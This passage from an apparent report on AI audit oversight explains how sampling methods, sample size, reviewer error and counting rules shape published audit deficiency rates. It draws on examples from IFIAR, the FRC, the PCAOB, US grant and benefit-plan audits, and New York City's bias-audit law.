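The recent rise in the rate is probably not due to changes in which regulators reply to the survey. Thirty regulators reported on listed audits in each of the last three years, and they account for 92% of the audits in the 2025 survey. IFIAR stopped including firms outside the six networks in 2015, but this does not explain the long fall in the rate after 2014. Leaving those firms out of the 2014 survey would have lowered that year's rate only from 47% to 46%.

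Regulators found lapses in communication with audit committees in 79 of 725 audits in the 2025 survey, up from 24 of 593 the year before. No other type of finding rose as much. IFIAR doesn't publish how many of those 79 audits had no other finding, so outsiders can't tell whether the overall rate would have risen without the communication lapses. If many had no other finding, the latest increase may reflect problems with auditors' communication more than problems with their evidence.

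The denominator also depends on the question. Regulators checked accounting estimates in 498 of the 836 audits and found problems in 112 of those, or 22%. Dividing 112 by 836 would be wrong because nobody checked the estimates in the other audits. Anyone who reports how often AI evaluators make a particular mistake will also need to count how often reviewers looked for it.

Rates based on few audits can also change a lot from year to year. Among audits of systemically important banks and insurers, the share with a finding rose from 32% in 2024 (7 of 22 audits) to 46% in 2025 (18 of 39), but IFIAR warns that trends in such a small group are not very informative.

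The survey's results also lag behind current practice. IFIAR published it in April 2026, but about 91% of its results concern accounts for 2023 or 2024. A firm that overhauled its methods in 2025 would see hardly any benefit in the published rate.

IFIAR warns against using the rate to judge a country, and the survey gives no rates by country or firm. The results cover only six networks, and some regulators select audits for reasons other than risk. National reports often don't supply the missing detail. Of the 41 regulators that report publicly on individual audits, 33 do not name the audit firm, seven name the firm but not the audited company, and one names both.

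### Grades in the UK

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, gives each audit one of four grades: good, limited improvements required, improvements required, or significant improvements required. The FRC's *Key Findings and Good Practice Report* sets out these grades. The FRC treats the first two as acceptable and usually reports them together.

In its 2025/26 cycle, the FRC inspected 116 audits, mostly of listed companies, banks and insurers. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that 79% got one of the top two grades, the same share as in the previous cycle. The number of audits in each row of the table is calculated from the FRC's totals and percentages.

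| Grade | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, or limited improvements required | 95 | 92 |
| Improvements required | 15 | 21 |
| Significant improvements required | 10 | 3 |
| All inspected audits | 120 | 116 |

The share of audits with the worst grade fell from 8% to 3% between the two years, while the share one grade above it rose. A regulator that published only the share of audits below the top two grades would have reported 21% in both years, and readers would have missed the change. Some of the change may be chance, as the numbers are small, but a reader who worries mainly about disastrous audits would want to know about it.

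The grades let readers choose their own threshold for a material deficiency. Someone who counts only the worst grade can use the 3%, and someone stricter can use the 21%. The PCAOB's readers have less choice, because they have to read the descriptions of the Part I.A audits to tell the milder cases from the serious ones.

Grades can also support different conclusions about the same firm. Half of BDO's audits got one of the top two grades in each cycle, but the number with the worst grade fell from four to one. In BDO's *ARAQ (Annual Review of Audit Quality) report* (2026), the head of audit was "encouraged by the progress". The FRC acknowledged some improvements but still called the level of recurring findings unacceptable. Both responses are reasonable. The FRC inspected only 14 BDO audits in the latest cycle, so one more acceptable audit would have raised the firm's score by seven percentage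 points.

An audit can get a good grade even when inspectors find problems with it. The FRC had findings on nearly half of the audits where it checked how the auditor had tested for impairment (a fall in the value of a company's assets), but many of these findings were minor enough for the audit to get an acceptable grade. If the FRC had published the share of audits with any finding, as IFIAR does, the UK would look much worse.

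The rate also depends on which audits are inspected and who inspects them. Outside the six largest firms, 46% of the audits that the FRC inspected got one of the top two grades. Professional accountancy bodies inspect other audits by firms in this group, mostly of private companies, charities and other smaller clients, and rated 92% of them good or generally acceptable. The FRC suggests that the gap may partly reflect the size and complexity of the audits it inspects. The professional bodies may also be more lenient, but the published figures can't show whether they are, because the two sets of inspectors looked at different audits.

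When the FRC consulted on its grading methods in 2025, audit firms worried about their reputations and about the media misreading the results. The professional bodies wanted more emphasis on learning and less on grades, but people who use audits wanted more explicit quality indicators and more comparisons between firms. IFIAR found that 16 of its member regulators rate individual audit files, but only two of them publish the ratings.

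The FRC has since moved away from grading every audit it inspects. From April 2026 it is grading fewer audits at firms that consistently do good work, according to its *An evolved audit supervision approach* (2026). It is also phasing in two kinds of ungraded inspection, one to follow up old problems and one to examine a single topic across several audits, and is piloting a third to check whether firms' internal monitoring can be trusted. It has dropped its aim of inspecting the audits of all the 350 largest listed companies over five years.

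This may be a better use of inspectors' time, but it will make the headline figure harder to compare with earlier years. The strongest firms will supply fewer of the graded audits, so the overall share with acceptable grades could fall even if every firm does as well as before. If the FRC had graded half as many audits at the four largest firms in 2025/26, with the same results at each firm, the headline figure would have been in the low seventies instead of 79%. The FRC could avoid a false alarm by publishing the grades for each group of firms separately, with the number of audits it graded in each.

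## Which audits are sampled, and how many

Like the FRC, any overseer that reviews only some audits reports a deficiency rate that depends on how it selects audits and how many it reviews, as well as on how good the audits are.

### Random, stratified and risk-based selection

In simple random selection, the overseer draws audits by lot. If it draws 40 of the 200 audits in the fictional programme, every audit has the same one in five chance of being chosen. The deficiency rate among the 40 will rarely match the true rate exactly, but it isn't systematically too high or too low, so it can serve as an estimate for all 200.

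In stratified selection, the overseer sorts the population of audits into groups, called strata, and samples at random within each one. The strata might be high-risk and ordinary audits, and the overseer can review a much larger share of one than of the other. Each stratum's deficiency rate applies only to that stratum, so to estimate the rate for the whole population, the overseer has to weight the strata by size.

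When inspectors choose audits by risk, the deficiency rate they find applies only to those audits. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) lists some of the criteria the PCAOB uses to choose audits, including a firm's earlier inspection results, the findings of its own internal inspections, and the inspection history of its partners. OpenAI's check of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, covered tasks that models often failed, so the rate it found likewise applies only to those tasks.

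An overseer can account for risk and still get a deficiency rate for the whole population, but it has to group audits into strata by risk and then sample randomly within each stratum.

### What the fictional overseer gains and loses

Suppose the fictional overseer can do 40 reviews a year, and reviews 30 of its 40 high-risk audits and 10 of its 160 ordinary ones. At the true deficiency rates of 30% and 10%, it should expect to find nine deficient audits in the high-risk group and one in the ordinary group, which is a raw rate of 25% (10 of 40).

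In a simple random sample of 40 audits, the overseer would find between five and six deficient ones on average, so concentrating on high-risk audits finds nearly twice as many for the same effort. This is a strong argument for concentrating on them, because once the overseer finds a deficient audit, it can warn the people who rely on that audit and make the auditor do the missing work. Both matter most if the high-risk audits cover the most dangerous AI systems.

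The cost is that the raw rate of 25% is a poor guide to the 200 audits, whose true rate is 14%. High-risk audits make up three-quarters of the sample but only a fifth of the population. The overseer can correct for this by giving each stratum its proper share:

estimated rate = (N₁/N) × (d₁/n₁) + (N₂/N) × (d₂/n₂)

The population has N audits, divided into two strata of N₁ and N₂ audits. The overseer reviews n₁ audits from the first stratum and n₂ from the second, and finds a material deficiency in d₁ and d₂ of them, respectively. With the expected results, the estimated deficiency rate is (40/200) × (9/30) + (160/200) × (1/10) = 6% + 8% = 14%.

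The same estimator has a more general form, which statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated rate = (1/N) × the sum of 1/πᵢ over all the deficient audits found

Here πᵢ is the probability that the overseer would select audit i. Each high-risk audit had a three in four chance, so each one reviewed stands for 1.33 audits. Each ordinary audit had a one in 16 chance and stands for 16. The nine deficient high-risk audits therefore stand for 12, and the one deficient ordinary audit stands for 16. Together they make 28 deficient audits out of 200, which is again 14%.

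The overseer can't calculate these weights unless it knows the selection probabilities. Suppose its inspectors chose the ten ordinary audits after tip-offs, and five were deficient. If the overseer still counted each as 16 audits, it would estimate a rate of 46%, more than three times the true one. The overseer can't correct this estimate afterwards, because nobody knows how likely an audit without a tip-off was to be chosen. If some audits had no chance of selection, for example because a developer's security rules kept reviewers away from the files, the estimated rate covers only the audits that the overseer could have picked.

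Even when the selection probabilities are known, concentrating reviews on high-risk audits makes the estimated rate less precise. The table compares four ways for the fictional overseer to allocate its 40 reviews. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate due to chance in which audits are selected.

| High-risk audits reviewed | Ordinary audits reviewed | Deficient audits found, on average | Expected raw rate | Expected weighted rate | Standard error of weighted rate |
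|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 5.6 | 14% | 14% | 4.8 points |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 20% | 14% | 5.2 points |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 25% | 14% | 7.4 points |
| 40 | 0 | 12 | 30% | No estimate possible | – |

If the overseer reviews only ten ordinary audits, a single deficient one can change its estimate by eight percentage points. About a third of the time, it would find none, and its estimate would probably be near 6%. If it found two, the estimate would be around 22%. An even split between the two groups looks like the best compromise. It finds 8 deficient audits instead of 10, but the estimate is much steadier. An overseer that cares only about finding faults would review all 40 high-risk audits, but it would learn nothing about the other 160, including whether it was right to call them ordinary.

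### How the PCAOB mixes its methods

In its 2025 inspection of Deloitte, the PCAOB reviewed 64 audits. It chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a team that examines current risks and emerging topics reviewed the other four. All three audits with a Part I.A deficiency were among the 48 chosen by risk.

The PCAOB says it chooses some audits at random to make it harder for firms to predict which ones it will inspect. It does not claim to estimate a deficiency rate for all of Deloitte's audits, and it warns that the ones it selects are not a representative sample. In 2021 the Center for Audit Quality reported that the PCAOB intended to choose more audits at random to learn more about audit quality within firms. At Deloitte, 12 of the 64 audits inspected in 2025 were chosen at random, about the same share as in 2023 (10 of 56).

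The PCAOB's risk criteria also change. In 2024 its staff focused particularly on regional banks, mutual funds with investments that are hard to value, and companies involved in mergers, according to the PCAOB staff update. They also reviewed more audits at the firms inspected every year, in response to greater risks in certain industries. Raw deficiency rates from years with different criteria therefore cover different mixes of audits.

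The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which puts the audit profession's case, argues that inspection results may not be representative of a firm's audits overall. That is correct, but the firm's true rate could be higher or lower than the raw rate. Choosing risky audits should raise the raw rate if inspectors can recognise risk, while reading only parts of each audit lowers it. Nobody has published enough to show which effect is larger.

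The PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* charts deficiency rates by selection method for the six largest firms. If randomly selected audits had as high a deficiency rate as risk-based selections, the inspectors' method of judging risk would need improvement. But readers would need to know how the PCAOB drew the random sample. If inspectors remove the riskiest audits first, the random sample represents only the remaining audits. If they draw about the same number from each firm, regardless of size, a combined rate has to weight each firm by the number of audits it performs.

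### A random sample of US grant audits

In June 2002 an official from the White House budget office told Congress that federal agencies had found serious faults in audits of organisations that spend federal grants. In some cases the auditors had gathered no evidence on whether the organisation followed the rules. The agencies had not sampled the audits statistically, so he couldn't say whether such faults were common enough to undermine the government's reliance on these audits. He asked for a statistically based measure.

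The President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, a body made up mainly of federal inspectors general, published its *Report on National Single Audit Sampling Project* in 2007. A single audit is a yearly audit of an organisation's accounts and its use of federal money. State and local governments and non-profit organisations had to obtain one if they spent at least $500,000 of federal money. The project reviewed only the audit work on federal money.

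The project team sampled from all 38,523 single audits above that threshold that the government accepted between April 2003 and March 2004. It split them into two strata by the amount of federal money involved and drew audits at random from each. If an audit covered more than three major federal programmes, the team reviewed the work on three of them, chosen at random. Auditors could respond to the faults before the reviewers decided on a category.

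An audit was unacceptable if readers could not rely on it, usually because the file had no evidence that the auditor had done the work behind at least one opinion. Reviewers treated undocumented work as not done, even when auditors insisted they had done it. Audits of "limited reliability" had significant faults that the auditor needed to correct before readers could rely on the whole audit without question.

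| Federal money spent | Audits in population | Audits reviewed | Acceptable | Limited reliability | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million or more | 852 | 96 | 63.5% | 12.5% | 24.0% |
| $500,000 to $50 million | 37,671 | 112 | 48.2% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| All audits, weighted | 38,523 | 208 | 48.6% | 16.0% | 35.5% |

The reviewers found 63 unacceptable audits among the 208, a raw rate of 30%. The weighted rate is higher because they reviewed about one in nine of the large audits but only one in 336 of the others, and the large audits were better. In the fictional programme, weighting lowers the rate because the overseer sampled the worse group more heavily. A reader who sees only a raw rate from an uneven sample can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

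The margins of error in the project's main results were between 5.3 and 7.8 percentage points at 90% confidence. That is precise enough to answer the official's question, because even at the low end of the estimated range, more than a quarter of single audits were unacceptable.

The 63 unacceptable audits covered only 4.8% of the federal money in the 208 audits reviewed. From the same reviews, a defender of the system could say that more than 90% of the money had an acceptable audit, and a critic could say that more than a third of audits were worthless. The rate by number of audits is the better measure of how auditors perform, while the rate by dollars comes closer to showing how much federal money lacks a reliable check. Neither rate measures how much money was lost or misspent.

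The Council weighted the 35.5% to represent all 38,523 audits, but not the 4.8%. Large audits supplied over 99% of the dollars in the sample but about 84% of those in the population. Applying each stratum's dollar rate (4.6% for large audits, 34.1% for the others) to its share of all the money gives about 9%. This correction is rough, because some of the money appears in more than one audit and a few enormous audits dominate the totals, but it suggests that the unweighted figure may be too low by about half.

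Reviewing at most three programmes per audit may also have made the largest audits look better than they were. If an auditor covered ten major programmes and did bad work on just one, the reviewers had a 30% chance of picking that one, whereas they would always have picked it in an audit with three programmes or fewer.

An overseer of AI audits could publish both kinds of rate, using each system's number of users in place of dollars. A deficient audit of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would then count for much more than a deficient audit of a product that hardly anyone uses.

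### A random sample of US benefit-plan audits

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Audit Quality Study* (2023) covers audits of pension, health and other employee benefit plans. Most plans with more than 100 participants must be audited every year. For plan years beginning in 2020, 4,300 accounting firms carried out 86,863 of these audits.

Department staff drew 307 plan audits at random from ten strata. To form the strata, they grouped audit firms into five sizes by how many plans each audited, then split each group into simple and complex plans. They read the auditors' files and rated up to 17 areas of each audit. An audit counted as deficient if at least one area had a major failing.

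After weighting, the department estimated that 30.0% of all plan audits were deficient, with a standard error of 2.7 points and so a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 35%. In the unweighted sample, 105 of 307 audits (34%) were deficient. An appendix table gives a weighted figure of 34.6% for "All Deficiencies", and the department does not explain why this differs from the 30.0%.

Weighting matters much more for the comparison with the previous study, published in 2015. The table uses the department's figures for both studies. The rates within each group are already weighted for simple and complex plans where needed.

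| Plans the firm audits a year | Audits in population, 2020 | Reviewed, 2023 study | Deficient, 2023 study | Reviewed, 2015 study | Deficient, 2015 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2,253 | 20 | 70% | 95 | 76% |
| 3–5 | 3,314 | 22 | 51% | 95 | 68% |
| 6–24 | 13,556 | 54 | 50% | 95 | 67% |
| 25–99 | 19,758 | 74 | 38% | 65 | 42% |
| 100 or more | 47,982 | 137 | 17% | 50 | 12% |
| All, weighted | 86,863 | 307 | 30% | 400 | 39% |

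In the 2015 study, reviewers found 234 deficient audits out of 400, a raw rate of 59%. Between that study and the later one, the raw rate fell by 24 points, to 34%, while the weighted rate fell by nine points. Most of the drop in the raw rate came from the sampling, because the 2015 study drew nearly three-quarters of its audits from firms that audited fewer than 25 plans, where deficiencies were most common.

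The department calls the nine-point fall statistically significant, but much of it reflects a change in which firms did the audits. Between the two studies, many firms with small practices stopped auditing benefit plans, and firms that audit 100 or more took on a larger share of the work. If every group had kept its deficiency rate from the 2015 study, this shift alone would have lowered the overall rate from 39% to about 31%. Calculating the effects in a different order attributes less of the fall to the shift, but still more than half. Plan members are better off either way. It's much less clear that a typical firm got better at auditing, and in the largest practices the estimated rate went up, though not by a statistically significant amount.

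The gap between small and large practices is much clearer. The U.S. Department of Labor's 2015 *Assessing the Quality of Employee Benefit Plan Audits* had already found that 76% of audits were deficient at the smallest practices and 12% at the largest. Random samples like these can improve risk-based selection by showing where deficiencies are most common. A reviewer would find the most deficient audits by starting with firms that audit one or two plans, where each review is about four times as likely to find one as at the largest practices. But the smallest practices do less than 3% of the audits, and by the department's rates, the largest practices produce about five times as many deficient audits in total.

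The study's dollar figures are much less reliable than its deficiency rate. The U.S. Department of Labor estimated that plans with deficient audits held $927 billion, probably around 8% of audited plan assets, and said this was $274 billion more than in the previous study. But the study's appendix gives a range from zero to $1.9 trillion for the new figure and from $264 billion to $1.2 trillion for the old one, so the increase could easily be noise. A few huge plans hold a large part of the assets, so the total depends heavily on whether the sample includes one with a deficient audit.

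### How sure a small sample can make anyone

A handful of reviews can establish little about a deficiency rate. In the department's results for complex plans audited by the largest practices, reviewers found one deficient audit among 17, a rate of 5.9% with a standard error of 5.9 points. The usual 95% confidence interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would start below zero, but a deficiency rate can't be negative.

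The Wilson interval avoids this. For each possible true rate, one asks whether the observed result would be surprising if that rate were correct, and keeps the rates for which it wouldn't be. For d deficient audits among n reviewed, with p = d/n and z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

For one in 17, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 27%. Over many random samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way will contain the true rate.

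Suppose the fictional overseer draws 40 audits by simple random selection and finds six with a material deficiency. The raw rate is 15%, and the Wilson interval runs from about 7% to 29%. At the low end, auditors are doing fairly well; at the high end, more than a quarter of their conclusions lack support. If the overseer had reviewed six audits and found one deficient, the raw rate would be similar, at 17%, but the interval would run from about 3% to 56%. Readers can't see this difference from the percentage alone, so an overseer should always publish the number of audits reviewed and the number found deficient beside it.

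The overseer needs about four times as many reviews to halve the width of the interval. Finding 24 deficient audits in 160 gives the same 15% rate, with an interval of about 10% to 21%.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. For the PCAOB's all-firm rate for 2024, 39% of just over 800 audits, the formula gives a range of about 36% to 42%. That range looks very precise, but it isn't a reliable estimate for all US company audits, because inspectors chose most of the 800 based on risk. A larger sample doesn't remove selection bias, and can make the problem worse by giving people more confidence in the wrong number.

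### When reviewers find nothing

If an overseer reviews ten audits and finds no material deficiency, its raw rate is zero, but few people would conclude that auditors never fail. The useful question is how high the true rate could be. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random reviews all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

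upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If ten reviews find no material deficiencies, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true deficiency rate is 26%. With 40 clean reviews, it is 7%. For larger samples, dividing three by the number of reviews gives nearly the same bound. An overseer needs 59 clean reviews in a row to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

A dozen random picks a year may encourage a firm to be careful, but Deloitte's results show that they are too few to measure its deficiency rate. Inspectors found no Part I.A deficiencies in the 12 Deloitte audits they picked at random in 2025, compared with deficiencies in 3 of the 48 they picked by risk. Twelve clean reviews are consistent with a rate as high as 22%, and if the random picks had the same 6% rate as the risk-based ones, there would be a 46% chance of finding no deficiencies in 12. The random picks in 2024 were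 also clean. Pooling the two years lowers the upper bound to about 12%, assuming that the rate stayed the same and that the draws covered all of Deloitte's audits.

### Small populations

The Wilson interval and the zero-failure bound assume that the population is much larger than the sample. When an overseer reviews a sizeable share of all the audits, it has less left to guess about, and it can shrink the standard error with the finite-population correction:

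corrected standard error = standard error × √( (N − n)/(N − 1) )

If a review covers 40 of 200 audits, the finite population correction is 0.90, which lowers the standard error by a tenth. The grant-audit project reviewed 208 of 38,523, so its correction is close enough to one that it hardly matters. Precision depends far more on the number of audits reviewed than on the share, so a large population doesn't need a proportionally large sample. The 112 smaller grant audits would have given almost the same precision in a population a tenth of the size.

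The correction can save an overseer a lot of work when the population is small. Estimating a rate near 14% to within five percentage points either way would take about 185 reviews in a very large population, but only about 97 for the fictional 200 audits. That is still nearly half of them, more than many overseers could manage.

Audits of frontier AI developers may number far fewer than 200. The Illinois Act, for example, requires yearly audits only of the largest frontier developers, and there may be fewer than ten of those. Suppose there are ten audits in a year, and an overseer picks six at random and finds one deficient. At least one of the ten is deficient, and at most five are, because only four remain unreviewed. The rate is therefore between 10% and 50%, a narrower range than the 3% to 56% from the Wilson formula.

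With so few audits, the overseer could review them all. The finite-population correction would then be zero, and so would the sampling error. If reviewers found one of six audits deficient, the rate for that year would be 17%, which would need no confidence interval if it only described what they found.

Reviewing every audit still leaves some uncertainty. Reviewers may have misjudged an audit, and with six audits one wrong decision changes the rate by 17 percentage points. They may also have read only part of each file, as PCAOB inspectors do, so that they reviewed every audit but only a sample of the work. An overseer with six audits can probably read much more of each one, and it should pick some of the parts at random so that it doesn't look only where it expects trouble.

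Most readers will also want to know how far to trust next year's audits. For that purpose, the six audits are a small sample of what these auditors might produce, even though they were the whole population for last year. The wide interval of 3% to 56% is then the better guide, and it may still be too narrow, because the formula treats the six audits as independent. If one firm carried out three of them with the same methods and staff, a flaw in its methods could make all three deficient at once, and the overseer would have learned less than it would from six independent audits. Pooling several years would help, but AI systems and audit methods change quickly, and a rate based on five years of audits might describe practices that auditors have already abandoned.

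## How reviewers and counting rules change the rate

An overseer that samples audits well can still publish a misleading rate if its reviewers miss faults, or if it counts faults in a way that readers don't expect. In New York, city staff and state auditors both checked whether the same 32 companies had complied with a law on automated hiring tools. The city found one problem, and the state found at least 17.

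### Two checks of the same 32 companies

The law is Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out the selection rate for each sex and race, then divides it by the rate of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

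In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how well New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 up to June 2025. City staff had looked at the websites and posted bias audits of 32 companies. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had published an audit, so the sample leaves out employers that published nothing. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out bias audits under the law and so has a stake in how the city enforces it.

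The state's 17 instances may involve fewer than 17 companies. Timko and Schmidt describe them as potential violations of the law's requirements and group them by kind (the quality of the bias audit, the auditor's independence, data and methods, and public posting), not by company. If each violation came from a different company, 17 of the 32 (53%) had a problem. If a company could commit at most one violation of each kind, as few as five companies (16%) could account for all 17. A count by company is needed before quoting 53% as the state's rate. The city's single problem involves one company in 32, or 3%.

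None of these percentages is a deficiency rate for bias audits, because an employer that hides its summary on an obscure web page breaks the posting rule even if its audit was good. The denominator is also uncertain, because DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the city reviewed 32 audits, and a company can post more than one.

The two offices probably differed mainly in what they looked for. City staff did not use their own formal "Enforcement Workbook" or consult the city's technology office about possible violations, according to DLA Piper. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) suggests that the city's criteria did not cover all of the law's requirements. A reviewer who does not check an auditor's independence, for example, will not find problems with it.

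The state Comptroller's count of 17 violations may be too high. The auditors called them potential violations, and the city department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to investigate all of the potential violations fully, so it's hard to say how many were real.

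In September 2026 the city announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help the department build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). If some of them review bias audits, the city will probably find more faults even if the audits are no worse than before.

### What researchers found in the published audits

*Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 study by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, examines the audits themselves more closely. A team of six researchers tried to collect every bias audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours, partly because they knew of no public register. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, which they counted as 116 audits by treating the results for each tool and job position separately. They copied the results into a common format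 agreed by consensus and checked every entry against the original.

A search found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that this gap doesn't prove employers are breaking New York City's Local Law 144, because they have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools. An outsider therefore can't tell how many audits should exist, and any deficiency rate covers only employers that chose to publish their audits.

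The law lets auditors use test data when they have too few records of real applicants, and 16% of the published audit reports did so. In some cases, the auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In others, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. An audit of random scores can't support any conclusion about how a tool treats real people, so it would have a material deficiency under the evidence test.

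Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants have no recorded group. If all x belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between two limits:

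s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

Suppose the tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women also screened 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 40 in 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If it instead selected all 50 women, their selection rate would be 60%, higher than the 50% rate for men.

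On this extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% assuming that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. These percentages show how little some of the audits could establish, and are not estimates of how many tools are biased. A reviewer would have to decide how much missing data makes a conclusion unsupported.

The study does not give a deficiency rate, because the researchers did not sort the 116 audits into deficient and sound ones. They attribute only a few of the problems to breaches of the law. An audit can follow the law and still be a poor test of bias, so a reviewer who checks compliance will pass audits that a reviewer who checks claims of fairness would fail.

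*Applied and Filtered* (2026) studied Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers looked at separate stages and types of job, they found five disparities, including one in shortlisting for full-time work, where the ratio was 0.758. The study argues that an audit limited to overall hiring figures, like those under Local Law 144, would have found no discrimination. Such an audit could support the conclusion that overall selection rates were similar, but not that the whole hiring process was fair.

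### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

An overseer can work out how reviewers' mistakes change a deficiency rate if it knows how often they make them. Let p be the true rate. Reviewers catch a share of the deficient audits equal to their sensitivity, and they wrongly flag a share of the sound audits equal to one minus their specificity. The rate they report is the sum of the two:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

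In the fictional programme, 28 of the 200 audits are deficient and 172 are sound. Suppose reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 read all 200. On average they catch 22.4 of the deficient audits and wrongly flag 8.6 of the sound ones, so they report a rate of 15.5%. With a sensitivity of 0.4, they catch only 11.2, and the reported rate drops to 9.9%.

The observed 15.5% is close to the true 14% only because the number of sound audits the reviewers wrongly flag nearly equals the number of deficient ones they miss. More than a quarter of the flagged audits are sound, which is unfair to the auditors who did them. The two kinds of mistake would cancel exactly at a true rate of 20%. The observed rate would be too high below that point and too low above it. Even if no audits were deficient, the reviewers would report a rate of about 5%.

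Reviewers' mistakes also make good and bad groups of audits look more alike. The true rates are 30% for the programme's high-risk audits and 10% for its ordinary ones. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.8 would report 27.5% and 12.5%, and those with a sensitivity of 0.4 would report 15.5% and 8.5%. The last two figures are close because the reviewers miss most faults, but someone comparing them might conclude that the overseer can barely recognise risky audits.

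Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

p = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct disease rates for imperfect tests. For the less sensitive reviewers, it gives (0.099 − 0.05) ÷ 0.35, which is again 14%.

The correction fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to one. Reviewers then flag sound audits as often as deficient ones, so their decisions provide no information and the formula divides by zero. The correction can also produce impossible rates in small samples. If reviewers with a specificity of 0.95 flag one audit in 40, the observed rate of 2.5% is lower than the 5% expected from false alarms alone, so the corrected rate is negative. An overseer could report that as zero, but it should also publish the range of true rates that fit the result.

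Even when the correction formula works, it makes the estimate less precise. In a random sample of 40 audits from a large population with a true rate of 14%, the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points if the reviewers are perfect. After correction, it rises to 7.6 points for reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.8 and 13.5 points for those with a sensitivity of 0.4. An overseer might do better to train its reviewers than to correct their results.

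Correcting the rate with a wrong assumption about the reviewers can be worse than not correcting it. Suppose an overseer believes its reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.8 when the true figure is 0.4. It would adjust the observed 9.9% to 6.5%, less than half the true rate. The overseer would make a similar mistake if it measured sensitivity on easy cases, such as a missing signature, and applied the result to hard ones, such as a model that may have recognised it was being tested. If sensitivity differs between groups of audits, the overseer needs to correct each group's rate separately before weighting them.

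To measure sensitivity and specificity, an overseer needs some audits whose true status it knows. It could plant faults in test files and see how many its reviewers find, although planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. It could also ask a more thorough panel to re-examine a random sample of audits, including ones the first reviewers cleared, because checking only the flagged audits would reveal false alarms but no missed deficiencies.

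New York has no such reference. If all 17 violations the state found were real and included the one the city found, the city caught about 6% of them. But that figure assumes the state's auditors made no mistakes, and it measures how often the city caught individual violations rather than deficient audits.

### More areas, more deficient audits

Because one material fault anywhere is enough to make an audit deficient, the rate depends on how many areas of the audit reviewers check. Suppose each area has a 5% chance of a material fault, and a fault in one area makes a fault in another no more or less likely. With k areas, the chance of at least one fault is:

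1 − 0.95ᵏ

This gives a rate of 5% for one area, 14% for three and 40% for ten. An overseer that checks ten areas will publish a rate eight times as high as one that checks a single area, even though the quality of the work in each area is the same.

Faults are unlikely to be independent, because a rushed or badly trained team will tend to make mistakes in several areas of the same audit. This concentrates the faults in fewer audits. The table keeps the average chance of a fault at 5% per area and changes only how the faults are spread across audits. In the "careless teams" column, a tenth of the teams have a 32% chance of a fault in each area and the rest have a 2% chance.

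| Areas checked | Faults always occur together | Careless teams | Independent faults | Faults never occur together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| 10 | 5% | 26% | 40% | 50% |

If each of ten areas has a fault rate of 5%, the share of deficient audits can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how often faults occur together. An overseer therefore can't work out that share from the fault rates alone. Publishing the average number of faults per deficient audit, as the international survey of audit regulators does, gives readers some idea of how much faults overlap.

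The US Department of Labor's reviewers, for example, rated up to 17 areas of each benefit-plan audit. If major failings were independent, a 2% chance of one in each area would make 29% of audits deficient, about what the department estimated. The failings probably weren't independent, so the typical rate per area may have been higher. Still, the share of work done badly can be much smaller than the share of audits rated deficient.

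False alarms add up in the same way. If a reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a fault in each sound area, and these errors are independent, an audit with ten sound areas has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Checking more areas raises a reviewer's chance of catching a deficient audit, but it lowers specificity unless someone confirms each finding.

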